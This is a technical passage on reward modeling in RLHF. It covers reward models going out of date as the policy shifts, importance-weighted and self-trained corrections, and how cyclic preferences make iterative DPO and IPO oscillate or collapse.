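A frozen reward model can become misleading as the policy moves away from the answers that the reward model was trained on. This happened in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the right label for each input stays the same. People would still judge any given pair of answers as before, but the policy now writes different pairs. If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, enough data would make it accurate everywhere. A real reward model only approximates them, and training makes it fit best on the kinds of answers that are common in the training data, just as a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve can be useless further along.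 More comparisons of the starting model's answers do not help, because they improve the fit on those answers rather than on the ones the policy now writes.

The standard correction is importance weighting. The developer retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

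where $\pi_1$ is the model that wrote the answers and $\pi_t$ is the current policy. Pairs that the current policy might still write count for more, and the rest count for less. The human preference probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the method needs no new labels or answers.

The raw weights are unusable in practice because a handful of pairs would determine the result. If an answer has 50 tokens and each has become 20% more probable, the ratio for that answer is about 9,100, and for two such answers it is 83 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 83 million into 1.02, and use a further adjustment to make the weights more even.

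The method was tested with PPO, in stages. After each stage, the reward model was retrained, the current policy became the new reference for the KL penalty, and PPO's critic was reset. On Reddit summaries, with a larger reward model in place of human judges, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training labels and judged the results, the win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%. Retraining twice lengthened the run from 549 minutes to 653.

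It is less clear that the weighting produced the gain. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the moving reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. So the moving reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, without any change to the reward model. The remaining four points are not much larger than the usual variation between runs. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would be the obvious check, since the weights are so close to one, but the reported comparisons do not include it.

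The correction changes only how the reward model is trained, so a developer could also use it in iterative DPO, though Ackermann and colleagues did not try this. The correction requires the probability of each old answer under the model that generated it. Nobody has those probabilities for a mixture of public datasets like the one used to train the reward model in *RLHF Workflow*.

Another approach is to train the reward model on the policy's new answers, again without new labels. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model has a second output, $V(x)$, which predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. During reinforcement learning, each new answer gets the advantage

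$$A(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - V(x).$$

The method leaves out answers with an advantage near zero and trains the reward model to score the better answers further above $V(x)$ and the worse ones further below it. It starts with only clear cases and adds closer ones as training proceeds.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a three-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on fixed preference pairs raised it only to 76.4%, and pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest raised it to 76.1%. Accuracy reached 76.5% when they froze the policy that wrote the answers, so the changing answers seem to have contributed. The improved reward model also produced a better policy with GRPO, raising the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2% and the win rate on a newer version of Arena-Hard from 30.2% to 33.9%.

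These gains are modest, as one would expect from a model that learns from its own scores. By the data-processing inequality, such training adds no information about what people prefer. It can make the scores more consistent, but it also strengthens systematic errors. If the reward model overrates a long-winded answer, training treats that answer as a good example. The benchmarks also consist of fixed answers from other models, so they do not show whether the reward model stayed accurate as the policy changed.

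Reusing old judgements therefore works, at best, only until new ones are collected. A developer who keeps a reward model must collect new preference labels for it as well as new answers from the policy, as Anthropic did in 2022 and Meta did for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

A reward model going out of date is the one failure that removing the model can fix, provided that people or a strong judge label the new answers directly. The developer then has to pay for every label. Using the policy's implicit reward instead makes the problem worse, because that reward is learned from the same old comparisons, and Lin and colleagues found that it loses more accuracy than an explicit reward model when the answers change.

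### Preferences that run in circles

Even a labeller that is always up to date and reports preferences perfectly can keep the loop from settling. Suppose that people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because A is clearer than B, B more thorough than C, and C friendlier than A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what repeated rounds do in this rock-paper-scissors situation. They work mainly with identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO that is easier to analyse. In IPO, the value of an answer is $w(y)$, the probability that it beats an answer drawn at random from those sampled in the current round. A perfectly trained round gives

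$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{w(y)/\beta}.$$

In this example, each winner in the cycle wins 80% of the time, the reference gives all three answers equal probability in every round, and β = 0.1. If all the sampled answers come from the current policy, its probabilities, in percent, change as follows.

| Round | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 | 30 |
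| 1 | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| 3 | 32 | 56 | 13 |
| 4 | 77 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 | 86 |

Paper gains while rock is common, scissors gain once paper is common, and so on. The swings grow even though the reference stays fixed. Stopping after round 4 would produce a different model than stopping after round 5, but neither model would be better.

Three settings determine whether this happens. Let $m$ be the extent to which the reference follows the policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a full reset. Let λ be the share of sampled answers that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed, even mixture, and let each winner win with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. The balanced policy is then unstable if

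$$m^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

In the example, the left side is 3. Taking half the answers from the fixed mixture lowers it to 0.75, and small disturbances then die out. Raising β has a similar effect. With a full reset, the policy is unstable no matter how weak the cycle is. A larger β and more off-policy answers also slow useful learning.

Bradley–Terry preferences rule out such circles, because each answer has one score whatever it competes with. A perfect round of DPO then arrives at the same policy regardless of which answers the developer samples, as long as every answer can occur. For two answers whose rewards differ by $\Delta r$, let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities after round $t$. Then

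$$\ell_{t+1} = m\,\ell_t + (1-m)\,\ell_0 + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

If $m < 1$, the log-ratio converges to $\ell_0 + \Delta r / \big((1-m)\beta\big)$, which is the usual DPO optimum with $\beta$ replaced by $(1-m)\beta$. With a full reset ($m = 1$), the ratio grows by the same factor every round, and the probability of the best answer approaches 1.

Chen, He and colleagues prove a corresponding result for IPO when preferences follow a consistent ranking and a larger gap in rank never makes the higher-ranked answer less likely to win, as under Bradley–Terry. With full resets, the policy converges to the top answer alone, which is not always desirable because its answers lose their variety. A partly fixed reference only slows or limits this concentration. They report the same two patterns, oscillation and collapse, for DPO. The two results therefore differ in whether they assume such a ranking,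 which Bradley–Terry preferences always have and cyclic preferences cannot have.

A weaker kind of convergence does not require a single best answer to dominate. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for methods related to SPIN, that the distance between the average of all policies over K rounds and equilibrium has a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. This average can be close to equilibrium even if the policy keeps circling it. Developers release the last policy, not the average, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the last policy converges.

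How often real preferences form cycles is uncertain. Chen, He and colleagues built preference tables from human ratings of four answers per prompt and kept 118 with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent ranking. For each pair of answers, they picked at random which quality to compare, and this itself creates cycles. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, stronger resets and more on-policy sampling increased oscillations in the tables with cycles and concentration in those with a consistent ranking. The simulations did not involve training a language model, and three or four rounds may be too few for a cycle to show.

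An explicit reward model helps guard against cyclic preferences. It gives each answer one score, so its labels cannot form a cycle, and the loop has a stable target as long as the model stays fixed. If the underlying preferences are truly cyclic, that target is arbitrary and depends on which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Labels that come directly from people or a prompted judge can be cyclic, so removing the reward model may make the problem worse. Retraining it on only the newest comparisons would also weaken the protection, because each version would score answers mainly relative to the current policy's outputs. Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, which kept answers from older policies in the data while adding new labels.
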